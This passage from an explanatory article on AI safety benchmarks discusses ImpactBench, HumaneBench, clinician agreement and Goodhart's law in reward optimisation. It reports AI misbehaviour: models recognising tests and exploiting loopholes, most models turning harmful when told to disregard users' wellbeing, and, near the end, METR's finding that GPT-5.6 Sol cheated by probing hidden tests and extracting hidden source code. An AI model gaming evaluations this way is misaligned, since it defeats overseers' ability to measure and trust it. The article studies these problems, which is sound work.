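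Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging a model's accuracy on the safe records and its accuracy on the unsafe ones. A program that always gives the same answer therefore scores 0.5. Specificity, which counts only the safe records, has the opposite weakness to F1, because a program that always answers "safe" scores a perfect 1.

The link with capability depends on which of these scores a researcher picks. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy and 0.16 for specificity, all calculated from the same answers. One researcher could correctly report that R-Judge is largely a capability test, and another could correctly report that it isn't. The link also depends on which models are tested. The correlation for specificity was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only their first nine models. So it makes little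 sense to discuss a benchmark's capabilities correlation without naming the score and the models.

A second false alarm of this kind was an apparent trade-off between R-Judge's specificity and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Among seven models, those that did better on specificity tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When seven of those 18 were picked at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction a quarter of the time.

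Even without a trade-off, one benchmark can't substitute for another. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last on specificity. AgentHarm gives credit for any harmful task that a model doesn't complete, whether it refused or tried and failed, so a model may look safe because it is incompetent. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral 8x22B did about as poorly as Llama on a test of graduate-level science but tied for last on AgentHarm.

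Two tests did agree well. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether jailbreaks work on models. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, a much narrower concept than "safety". The estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once and call their analyses exploratory. Still, the result suggests that benchmarks are more likely to agree when their designers set out to measure the same specific behaviour.

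### Whether safety should improve with capability

One could reply that a safety score should rise as models improve. A chatbot that knows which medicines interact is safer to consult than one that doesn't, and a patient who takes a dangerous combination is harmed equally whether the chatbot was ignorant or careless. If truthfulness depends partly on knowledge, scores on a truthfulness test should too.

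The reply is correct about validity. Jacobs and Wallach hold that two measures should correlate only as far as their constructs are related, and some safety constructs are closely related to capability. A correlation of 0.81 with capability therefore doesn't prove that TruthfulQA fails to measure truthfulness. Adjusting every safety score for capability could remove part of what the developer wanted to measure.

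But Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with what counts as progress in safety research. If a score rises whenever a company trains a bigger model, a higher score is no evidence that the company's safety team achieved anything. They argue that researchers should work on the problems that will persist as models improve, and leave the others to that general improvement. This is sensible advice about research budgets, but less useful to people who use small, cheap models. They also point out that more capable models bring greater dangers, such as knowledge of weapons, so a model can become more truthful and more hazardous at once.

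A developer can often separate safety from capability by holding capability fixed, as Chen and colleagues did by rejecting any training method that made their small model worse at other tasks. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep to such rules once a benchmark becomes popular, and would rather build the control into the score, as the better calibration measure does. Wang and colleagues compared 41 models from 12 organisations and found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who made them. They don't claim to know why, but the result is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety.

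For a contested value, people may also disagree about how closely the score should follow capability. A more capable chatbot could give the user with the boyfriend wiser advice, or it could be better at talking her into something. Critics would need a view on which to expect before treating a high correlation with capability as a fault in a wellbeing benchmark.

All of these audits compare tests with other tests, so they can miss errors that the tests share. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it could score as safe on several well-designed benchmarks and still be unsafe. Developers can discover this only by checking how the model behaves in real use and what happens to people as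 a result.

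## How benchmarks for user wellbeing are built and what they show

Many safety benchmarks score a model's answer to a single question. A chatbot's effect on a user usually depends on a whole conversation, so some wellbeing benchmarks use a second language model to play the user. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several other universities released a large benchmark of this kind, ImpactBench, in October 2026. It grew out of a 2025 workshop of 80 experts from more than 40 institutions, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported it.

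### From a concern to a verdict

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks a chatbot to choose for her. A teacher who worries that chatbots make too many such choices for people can submit the learner's agency as a construct through the project's open call, along with evidence that it matters. The researchers also took constructs from published benchmarks and lists of harms.

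Claude Opus 5 then drafted metrics from each source, and the researchers revised them. Each metric is one observable behaviour, labelled desirable or harmful. For instance, inviting the learner to weigh the courses against her own interests is desirable, and making a value judgement on her behalf is harmful. The suite has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, 460 for desirable behaviours and 349 for harmful ones.

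For each metric, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A scenario describes who the user is, what she wants from the chatbot, and her hidden aim of making the chatbot fail. It also fixes a few of her moves, which the researchers call anchors. For example, an anchor might have the learner say on her third turn that enrolment is about to close.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the user. Five experts who didn't know which model was which had rated it the most realistic of six candidates. It sent short messages, to which a program added typing errors, and changed tactics when the chatbot deflected. Each conversation lasted at most six turns. The anchors gave every chatbot roughly the same test without a fixed script. In comparisons between repeat runs of a scenario, the planned objectives covered differed 6.1% of the time with anchors and 18.9% without them.

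Finally, GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the LLM judge. It read each conversation alongside the definition of the behaviour and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. The researchers did not tell it whether the behaviour was desirable or harmful. If the chatbot had only compared the two courses, it would have failed the metric, because it had not invited the learner to do any thinking. The total comes to

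809 metrics × 3 scenarios × 2 ages × 10 models = 48,540 conversations

The metric for the learner reflects an opinion about how people should make decisions, much like the minus two in the invented boyfriend rubric. The learner asked for a recommendation, and a desire theorist might well think she should get one. But anyone can look up the metric on the project's website, read the conversations and the judge's reasons, and object, which is an improvement on a percentage published without a definition.

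### What the ten models did

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for one. They did best on privacy and security. They did worst on learning, where they showed desirable behaviours 45.9% of the time and avoided harmful ones only 16.3% of the time. A simulated student with a deadline, for example, asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. It first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. (It did refuse to invent the citations.)

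In another conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but dull job against a better one in a more expensive city, far from family and friends. Terra offered a way to compare them and asked sensible questions. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, Terra wrote "Turn down this offer." The user challenged this, and Terra said it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues class this as a failure, even though most of the conversation was the kind of help they wanted to see.

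If one lapse can decide a verdict, the scoring rule may produce some of the gap between 68.7% and 53.1%. Suppose that a single instance anywhere in six turns always settled the matter, and that what a model did in one turn had no bearing on the next. A model that showed a desirable behaviour in 18% of its turns would pass

1 − 0.82⁶ ≈ 70%

of the time. If it showed a harmful behaviour in only 10% of its turns, it would pass

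0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

of the time. These results are close to the real ones, although the imaginary model does the right thing in fewer than one turn in five. The actual rule is less crude, because the judge also gets instructions on how to weigh conflicting evidence. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves warn that the gap doesn't show that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful, since the two kinds of metric test different behaviours.

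The percentages also don't estimate how often chatbots misbehave with real people, because the simulated user was trying to make the chatbot fail. The team's own experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of the conversations they sampled. Real users sometimes push this hard, but probably not most of the time.

ImpactBench includes seven harmful behaviours that involve intruding on a user's planning. Ten models each had six conversations for each behaviour, and all 420 conversations failed. This looks more like a fault in the test than a finding about the models. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the rubric and the judge need further checks before anyone attributes the failures to the models. People may disagree about what counts as intruding, so these checks can't be as simple as running code, which was enough for SWE-bench Verified.

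### How well the judge agrees with people

To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had it score 240 conversations three times each. It gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them, so the result depended partly on chance for about one in six. It was more consistent on harmful behaviours (90% unanimous) than on desirable ones (75%), perhaps because harmful behaviours such as using a pet name are easier to spot than desirable ones such as inviting the user to reflect.

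A panel of 19 outside experts in fields such as psychology and communication also reviewed a sample. The judge matched the majority of the experts in 83.3% of cases. Two raters who tossed coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

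Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. The panel's figure was 0.667, which is what the formula gives if chance agreement is 50%:

(0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

This is respectable, but the review was small, covering 18 of the 809 metrics. Only 36 conversations had four or five reviewers, and those came from an earlier set of models. Another 126 had one reviewer each.

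The experts agreed with each other less than the headline figure might suggest. All 36 conversations reviewed by several experts tested metrics from HumaneBench, another wellbeing benchmark. When experts rated whether a chatbot had given a learner step-by-step support as pass, borderline or fail, two experts chose the same label only 44.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.121 for this metric. It was about 0.5 for the other three metrics, such as whether the chatbot encouraged the user to see other people. When five experts split three to two, the judge can agree with the majority and still disagree with two of them.

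Some experts raised questions about values, such as whether "real-world" social connection includes talking to people online and whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. In 20 of 33 assessments, the experts thought the example conversations tested the metric properly. They were unsure in ten and said no in three. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls the findings preliminary and says that several definitions are still under review.

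The judge was also one of the ten models under test. It came second on both kinds of metric, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family. This may be a coincidence, or it may be bias, since language models sometimes favour their own writing. Scoring the conversations again with another company's model would be an easy check. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a clinician-reviewed set of mental-health conversations from OpenAI's broader HealthBench, uses judges from more than one company.

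### How the weights change the ranking

Each conversation counts equally in ImpactBench's main results, so the benchmarks that supplied the most metrics carry the most weight. Two of the 26 benchmarks, a Stanford list of chatbot harms and the child-safety benchmark KORA, supplied 183 of the 349 harmful behaviours. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with every benchmark counting equally. The table shows how often the top five models avoided harmful behaviour under each method.

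| Model | Conversations count equally | Benchmarks count equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Luna falls from second place to fourth, though only 0.8 points separate second from fourth under the new method. Weighting the benchmarks equally is no more neutral, because the single harmful behaviour in each of two benchmarks then counts as much as all 109 on the Stanford list combined. Terra led Luna by 0.2 points on desirable behaviours, but dropping either the Stanford list or KORA put Luna ahead.

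The broad pattern is more robust. Terra ranks first at avoiding harm whichever single benchmark the researchers leave out, and the same five models rank above the other five under both methods. Most of the 26 benchmarks also rank the ten models in a similar order to the rest of the suite, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 for desirable behaviours and 0.80 for harmful ones. But all of ImpactBench's metrics use the same scenario writer, simulated user and judge, so some of the agreement may come from this shared method, as Desai and colleagues found with scoring formats.

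ImpactBench's "AI Nutrition Label", a one-page summary for the public, gives each model an overall grade, although MIT Media Lab says the benchmark imposes no single weighting and identifies no best model. Luna gets a B− and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, for overall scores of 0.71 and 0.69. A parent who chooses between them by grade is relying on a weighting and a difference of 0.02.

### Four ideas of what is good for a user

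Other designers start from narrower or different ideas of wellbeing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard et al., 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, whose idea of wellbeing comes close to an objective-list theory. It covers seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, money, and faith. A model answers single questions. Some have an answer key, and an LLM judge scores the others against a rubric.

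The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, so one weak area lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. A model with 90 in six areas and 30 in faith would have an ordinary average of about 81 but a geometric mean of about 77. A reader without religious beliefs might wonder why a low faith score should lower the total at all, while a religious reader might think it should lower the total more.

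HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) measures a single value, whether an assistant leaves the user in charge. Assistants score higher when they ask clarifying questions, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, keep social boundaries and don't manipulate the user's values. These behaviors can conflict even within one benchmark. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but did worst at not manipulating users' values.

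In *INTIMA* (2026), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite study only companionship. They wrote 368 messages like those people send to a chatbot they have grown attached to, and sorted the replies by whether they reinforced the companionship or maintained a boundary. Most of the models they tested reinforced companionship far more often than they maintained a boundary. These results don't show that reinforcing companionship is bad for everybody. A lonely man of 80, for example, might be better off with a warm reply than with a reminder that he is talking to software.

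HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, a group of developers and researchers in Silicon Valley. It scores replies from −1 to 1 on eight principles, including respecting the user's attention, giving real choices and protecting dignity. Its 800 scenarios include eating disorders, toxic relationships and, as ForkLog reports, a student who plans to stay up all night before an exam.

ImpactBench includes metrics adapted from three of these benchmarks, so it is possible to compare how the same ten models did on each.

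| Source of the metrics | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | 80.1% | 53.9% |
| HumanAgencyBench | 72.7% | 45.8% |
| HumaneBench | 64.4% | 34.0% |

Every test used the same user simulator and the same judge, but the models still look considerably better by the Flourishing AI Benchmark's idea of wellbeing than by HumaneBench's. Some of the difference may come from the difficulty of the scenarios rather than the values behind them.

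### Telling a model to disregard the user

HumaneBench also tests how instructions change a model's behavior, which the other benchmarks mostly leave out. It runs each model through the scenarios under its usual settings, then with an instruction to put the user's wellbeing first, and then with an instruction to disregard it. A business that builds an app on another company's model writes standing instructions of this kind, and a business that earns money from long conversations has a reason to write ones that disregard the user's wellbeing.

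According to ForkLog, scores rose by 16% on average when models were told to put wellbeing first, but 10 of the 15 models turned from helpful to harmful behaviour when told to disregard it. Built In names four that remained helpful: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Can AI Be Humane?*, an event notice from Building Humane Technology, gives the number of models as 14. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the method matters more than which models did well.

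This test partly measures obedience. A novelist might want a chatbot to write a manipulative character, and a model that always refused would be less useful to her. A bad result means that a model's good behaviour depends on who writes its instructions, not that the model normally harms people. That dependence still matters to a parent considering a companion app.

The Romanian technology site TechRider reports that people scored some replies by hand to calibrate the criteria, and that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then did the scoring together. Two of these judges were among the four models that held up, and the companies that made those two judges also made the other two models. Using three judges is better than using one because no single model can decide a score, but this panel wasn't independent of the models that held up.

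Even under the usual settings, most models failed to respect users' attention. They encouraged users to keep talking when they had already been talking for hours or were putting off things in real life. ImpactBench found something similar, with a pass rate of 1.7% on its metric for not soliciting further engagement.

### One reply, two scores

A user has been writing to a chatbot for three hours, and it is past one in the morning. She asks again whether she should leave her boyfriend. The chatbot replies, "What was tonight's argument about, and what would you miss if you left?"

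This reply would probably score well on HumanAgencyBench because it asks for missing information and leaves an important decision to her. It could score badly on HumaneBench because it prolongs a conversation that has already gone on too long. If the chatbot told her to get some sleep and ring a friend in the morning, the scores might well be reversed.

Both benchmarks would be reasonable. One designer cares most about who decides, and the other about how the user spends her night. A more careful definition might help, such as one that allows questions that move a decision forward and penalises those that only keep the user talking. But the same question can do either, and a judge who sees only the transcript may not be able to tell which it did.

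### Where clinicians should agree

How a chatbot responds when a user may be in danger should be the easiest part of wellbeing to agree on. Hardly anyone thinks it should help a suicidal person to die, or ignore someone who says they have a suicide plan.

VERA-MH, a benchmark from the American mental-health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. Language models play users who vary in their level of risk and how openly they discuss it. In a validation study, licensed clinicians at Spring Health separately rated the chatbot's safe and unsafe behaviour in the simulated conversations, using the same rubric as the LLM judge. The clinicians agreed fairly well with each other (0.77 after correcting for chance). The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81, and it changed little when the researchers used a different model as the judge.

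This agreement is much better than the HumaneBench metrics achieved with ImpactBench's experts. However, the clinicians worked for the company that made the benchmark, so they may have shared habits that other clinicians lack. They also gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, which makes good agreement about how a chatbot treated those users weaker evidence of how it would treat real patients.

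*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, January 2026) reported a far less encouraging result. Three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate language models' replies to people with mental-health problems. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, so most of the variation came from something else. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about suicide and self-harm.

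A low intraclass correlation can be misleading when all the replies are about equally good, because the raters then have little real difference to detect. But the interviews suggest that the psychiatrists' different priorities also lowered the correlation. Each psychiatrist had a consistent approach. One put immediate safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and another paid more attention to the person's culture.

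Psychiatrists may disagree about how a chatbot should respond to a user who writes, "Sometimes I think everyone would be better off without me." One who puts safety first may want the chatbot to give her a crisis line at once. Another who cares about engagement may think a phone number in the first reply feels dismissive, and may want it to ask what happened today. Both want to keep her alive, so their disagreement is partly about facts that a trial could in principle settle, such as whether people stop talking when they receive a phone number. But they may also differ over how much distress or loss of trust is worth accepting for a small reduction in risk, which a trial could not settle.

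The two studies needn't contradict each other. VERA-MH scores particular safe and unsafe behaviours in one kind of emergency, and people find it easier to agree on whether a chatbot did something specific than on how good its reply was. Part of the agreement may therefore come from decisions already built into the rubric. If a rubric requires the chatbot to direct the user to human help, the clinicians only have to judge whether it did, even if they would have waited before doing so themselves.

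### Keeping only what experts agree on

A benchmark designer can deal with disagreement over criteria by dropping the disputed ones. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, from September 2026, includes only criteria that experts agree on. OpenAI also uses a separate panel of lay users.

It is easy to see why this makes a score more reliable. Take an invented rubric with 100 criteria, 60 of them clear and 40 disputed. Two experts who apply it agree 95% of the time on the clear ones and 60% of the time on the disputed ones. Across the whole rubric they agree

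0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%

of the time. If the designer drops the disputed criteria, agreement rises to 95%, although neither expert has changed their mind about anything.

When expert raters agree more, a developer can be more confident that a better score isn't due to a change of raters, and an LLM judge has a more consistent standard to match. Companies also don't lose points for following one respectable school of psychiatry instead of another. If a model fails a criterion that nearly every expert accepts, such as responding when someone describes a plan to kill themselves, the developer has no good excuse.

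But the score covers less once the criteria that experts disagree on are dropped. For example, one chatbot might give a user a crisis line straight away, while another first asks about her day. If the experts couldn't agree on which response is better, the benchmark would drop that criterion, and the two chatbots could get identical scores. A person choosing between them would learn nothing from the scores about the difference that matters most to her. Chatbots might also reach the top score sooner, since developers have often already trained for the criteria that everybody accepts.

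Discarding criteria that experts disagree on reduces a benchmark's content validity, which matters more if the benchmark keeps a name as broad as "mental health". Designers could reduce the problem by publishing the discarded criteria and how the experts split, so that readers could see what the score leaves out. Some researchers propose keeping the disagreement in the score itself.

Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that they are right. Psychiatrists with similar training may all approve of a reply that patients find cold. Lay users can notice this, which is a good reason to ask them separately instead of averaging their answers with the experts'. But lay users may also like a reply that flatters them, so a disagreement between the two panels doesn't show which to believe.

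### Nobody in the conversation to help or harm

All of these benchmarks grade what a model does without measuring what happens to a person afterwards, as their designers often acknowledge. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that passing a metric for supporting agency does not show that users become more autonomous, less dependent, healthier or better at learning. In their study, separate language models wrote the scenario, played the learner and judged the result, so there was no real learner who could report whether she enjoyed the course.

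Researchers have not yet compared ImpactBench scores with how users' lives turn out, the way Kahane compared crash-test readings with road deaths. It is therefore still an assumption that learners end up better off when a chatbot invites them to weigh their options than when it gives them a straight answer. This may be true of most learners but not of those who have already spent months thinking about their options.

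Six turns are also too few to capture some of the harms that worry people most, such as dependence on a chatbot or the slow loss of a skill, which may take months to develop. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say their conversations cannot represent such processes. They also tested the models directly rather than the finished products, which may add a memory of earlier conversations or extra safeguards. And they couldn't rule out that some models recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

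*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper from August 2026, recommends asking consenting users, days or weeks after a conversation, how they are doing. Researchers could use existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale or one based on Seligman's PERMA framework, along with questions about the particular decision. For the user with the boyfriend, that might mean asking a month later whether she regrets what she did.

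## What optimisation does to a proxy

The wellbeing benchmarks described so far grade existing models. A developer can also use a wellbeing score to pick the best of several versions of a model, or train a model to raise the score. Comparing more versions or training for longer puts more *optimisation pressure* on the score. Goodhart's law predicts that the score will then tend to stop tracking wellbeing. But sometimes wellbeing keeps rising for as long as the score does, depending on what kind of error the score contains.

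### When a noisy score does no harm

Suppose a chatbot drafts several replies to the boyfriend question, and the developer wants the one that serves the user best. Assume for now that each reply has a true value, V. An LLM judge gives it a proxy score, P, which is off by an error, E:

P = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The developer keeps the reply with the highest P.

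| Replies to choose from | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true value | True value if the judge made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The judge overstates the winner's value by a factor of two, because a reply that comes first out of 100 is usually both good and lucky. But the winner's true value still rises as the developer adds replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal distributions, which for averages of zero is

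expected V = P × variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of E)

Here the expected true value of a reply is half of P. If the judge's errors were twice as large, it would be a fifth of P, and the highest-scoring of 100 replies would have an average true value of 1.12. That is lower than the 1.77 expected with the original errors, but much better than picking a reply at random.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways in which pursuing a proxy can fail. They call this one *regressional*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome. A developer who knows how large the errors are can correct for them by shrinking every score, for example by half. This gives her a more accurate estimate of how good the top reply is, but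 the same reply still ranks first.

### Rare but enormous errors

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are practically impossible. But an LLM judge might make small errors on nearly every reply and, very rarely, give an absurdly high score to one that contains some odd phrase. Its errors would then be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than they would under a bell curve.

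Suppose the developer keeps every reply that scores above a threshold. The table compares the earlier normal errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Threshold for P | Average V, normal errors | Average V, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold from 3 to 10 makes the surviving replies worse. A reply can score above 10 because it is astonishingly good or because the judge made a freak error, and the freak error is far more likely. (These errors are also more spread out overall, but that isn't the cause. Normal errors with the same spread would still give an average V of about 2.6 in the last row.)

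In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that under conditions like these, the selected replies end up no better than average as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the users in this example would be no worse off than if the developer had picked a reply at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

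Kwa and colleagues also proved that if large errors are rare enough and independent of true value, the average true value of the selected replies keeps rising without limit, provided that V has no upper limit. But in practice, errors probably depend on true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows why the assumption matters. A judge scores excellent and terrible replies exactly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have no heavy tail and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a reply that scores 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one whose score was raised by error, because errors never raise the score of an excellent reply.

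### What the score leaves out

A score can also be accurate about everything it covers and still omit something people value. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment, where a worker divides limited attention among several tasks. If a factory pays by the piece, its workers may make more pieces of lower quality, or neglect the machines. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the measured one, and the best contract can even be a fixed wage.

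Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They imagine a content recommendation service whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The true value is the sum of these four amounts. User attention and screen space are limited, so their squares can't add up to more than 100. Wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, and the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the score.

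Suppose the service starts with high diversity and wellbeing, and that no amount can fall below zero. An optimiser could raise the score along this path:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The service improves at first, because it started with too little revenue and engagement, but then declines until it is worse than when it started. The score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would have no reason to stop at 10.

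Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome extends beyond their example. If the optimisation settles on a final state, everything the designer values but left out of the score ends at its lowest possible level. The total loss can be arbitrarily large if that level is low enough and pushing any one quality far enough eventually sacrifices more value than it adds.

Leaving a quality out of a rubric does more damage when that quality trades off against the ones the rubric rewards. If a chatbot could ask about a user's safety without losing any warmth, a rubric that ignored warmth would do little damage. But users stop reading when a reply is too long, so a developer who rewards ten kinds of useful content will probably lose some of what she forgot to list.

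### Reward models and the point of decline

These results are about idealised optimisers. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, looked for the same pattern in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

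Paying people to judge every stage of the training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and checked the gold score at each step. They used reinforcement learning in one set of experiments and best-of-n sampling in another, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the example with the judge.

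To compare runs they needed to know how far the chatbot's behaviour had moved from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply the new chatbot might give, you divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm, then average over the new chatbot's replies. An unchanged chatbot has a KL divergence of zero. For best-of-n it is approximately

KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

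using natural logarithms, so the best of 10 gives 1.4 and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β × log *d*)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score climbs at first, and β describes how quickly the gain erodes. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the peak comes at *d* = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 replies. The gain is gone at *d* = 4, which means picking the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

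Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The gold score didn't peak any earlier when the chatbot was larger, which is mildly reassuring, although only two sizes were tested.

The harmless kind of noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy did. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call *extremal* failure, where the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down outside the range in which people observed it. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length even after answers have become tedious. Length may also illustrate the *causal* variant. If informative answers merely tend to be longer, padding an answer won't make it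 informative.

Kwa and colleagues saw no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores from two publicly available reward models. With light tails and independent errors, the gold score should not have declined as it did. Their preferred explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also tend to make a reply bad. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

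Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Correcting for the length of replies didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

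Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much more optimisation a developer can afford if she collects more comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number, M:

peak gain = *a* + *b* × √(log M)

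Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99% of the variation, though a plain logarithm did almost as well. The pattern held when added noise changed a third of the labels.

All of these experiments used a model in place of people as the gold standard, so they measure only how far a proxy drifts from that model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which they did not measure. For a contested value, this second gap may well be the larger one. If the people who compare the replies prefer a firm verdict on the boyfriend, a reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would still train the chatbot to give verdicts.

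### When the model interferes with the scorer

Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining variant is *adversarial*, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as adversaries attempting to game the chosen proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it in 2022 because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became more capable.

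By 2026 evaluators could see it happening. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

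METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

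The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer, the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The last figure implies that Sol could do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks, although none of the tasks was anywhere near that long. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

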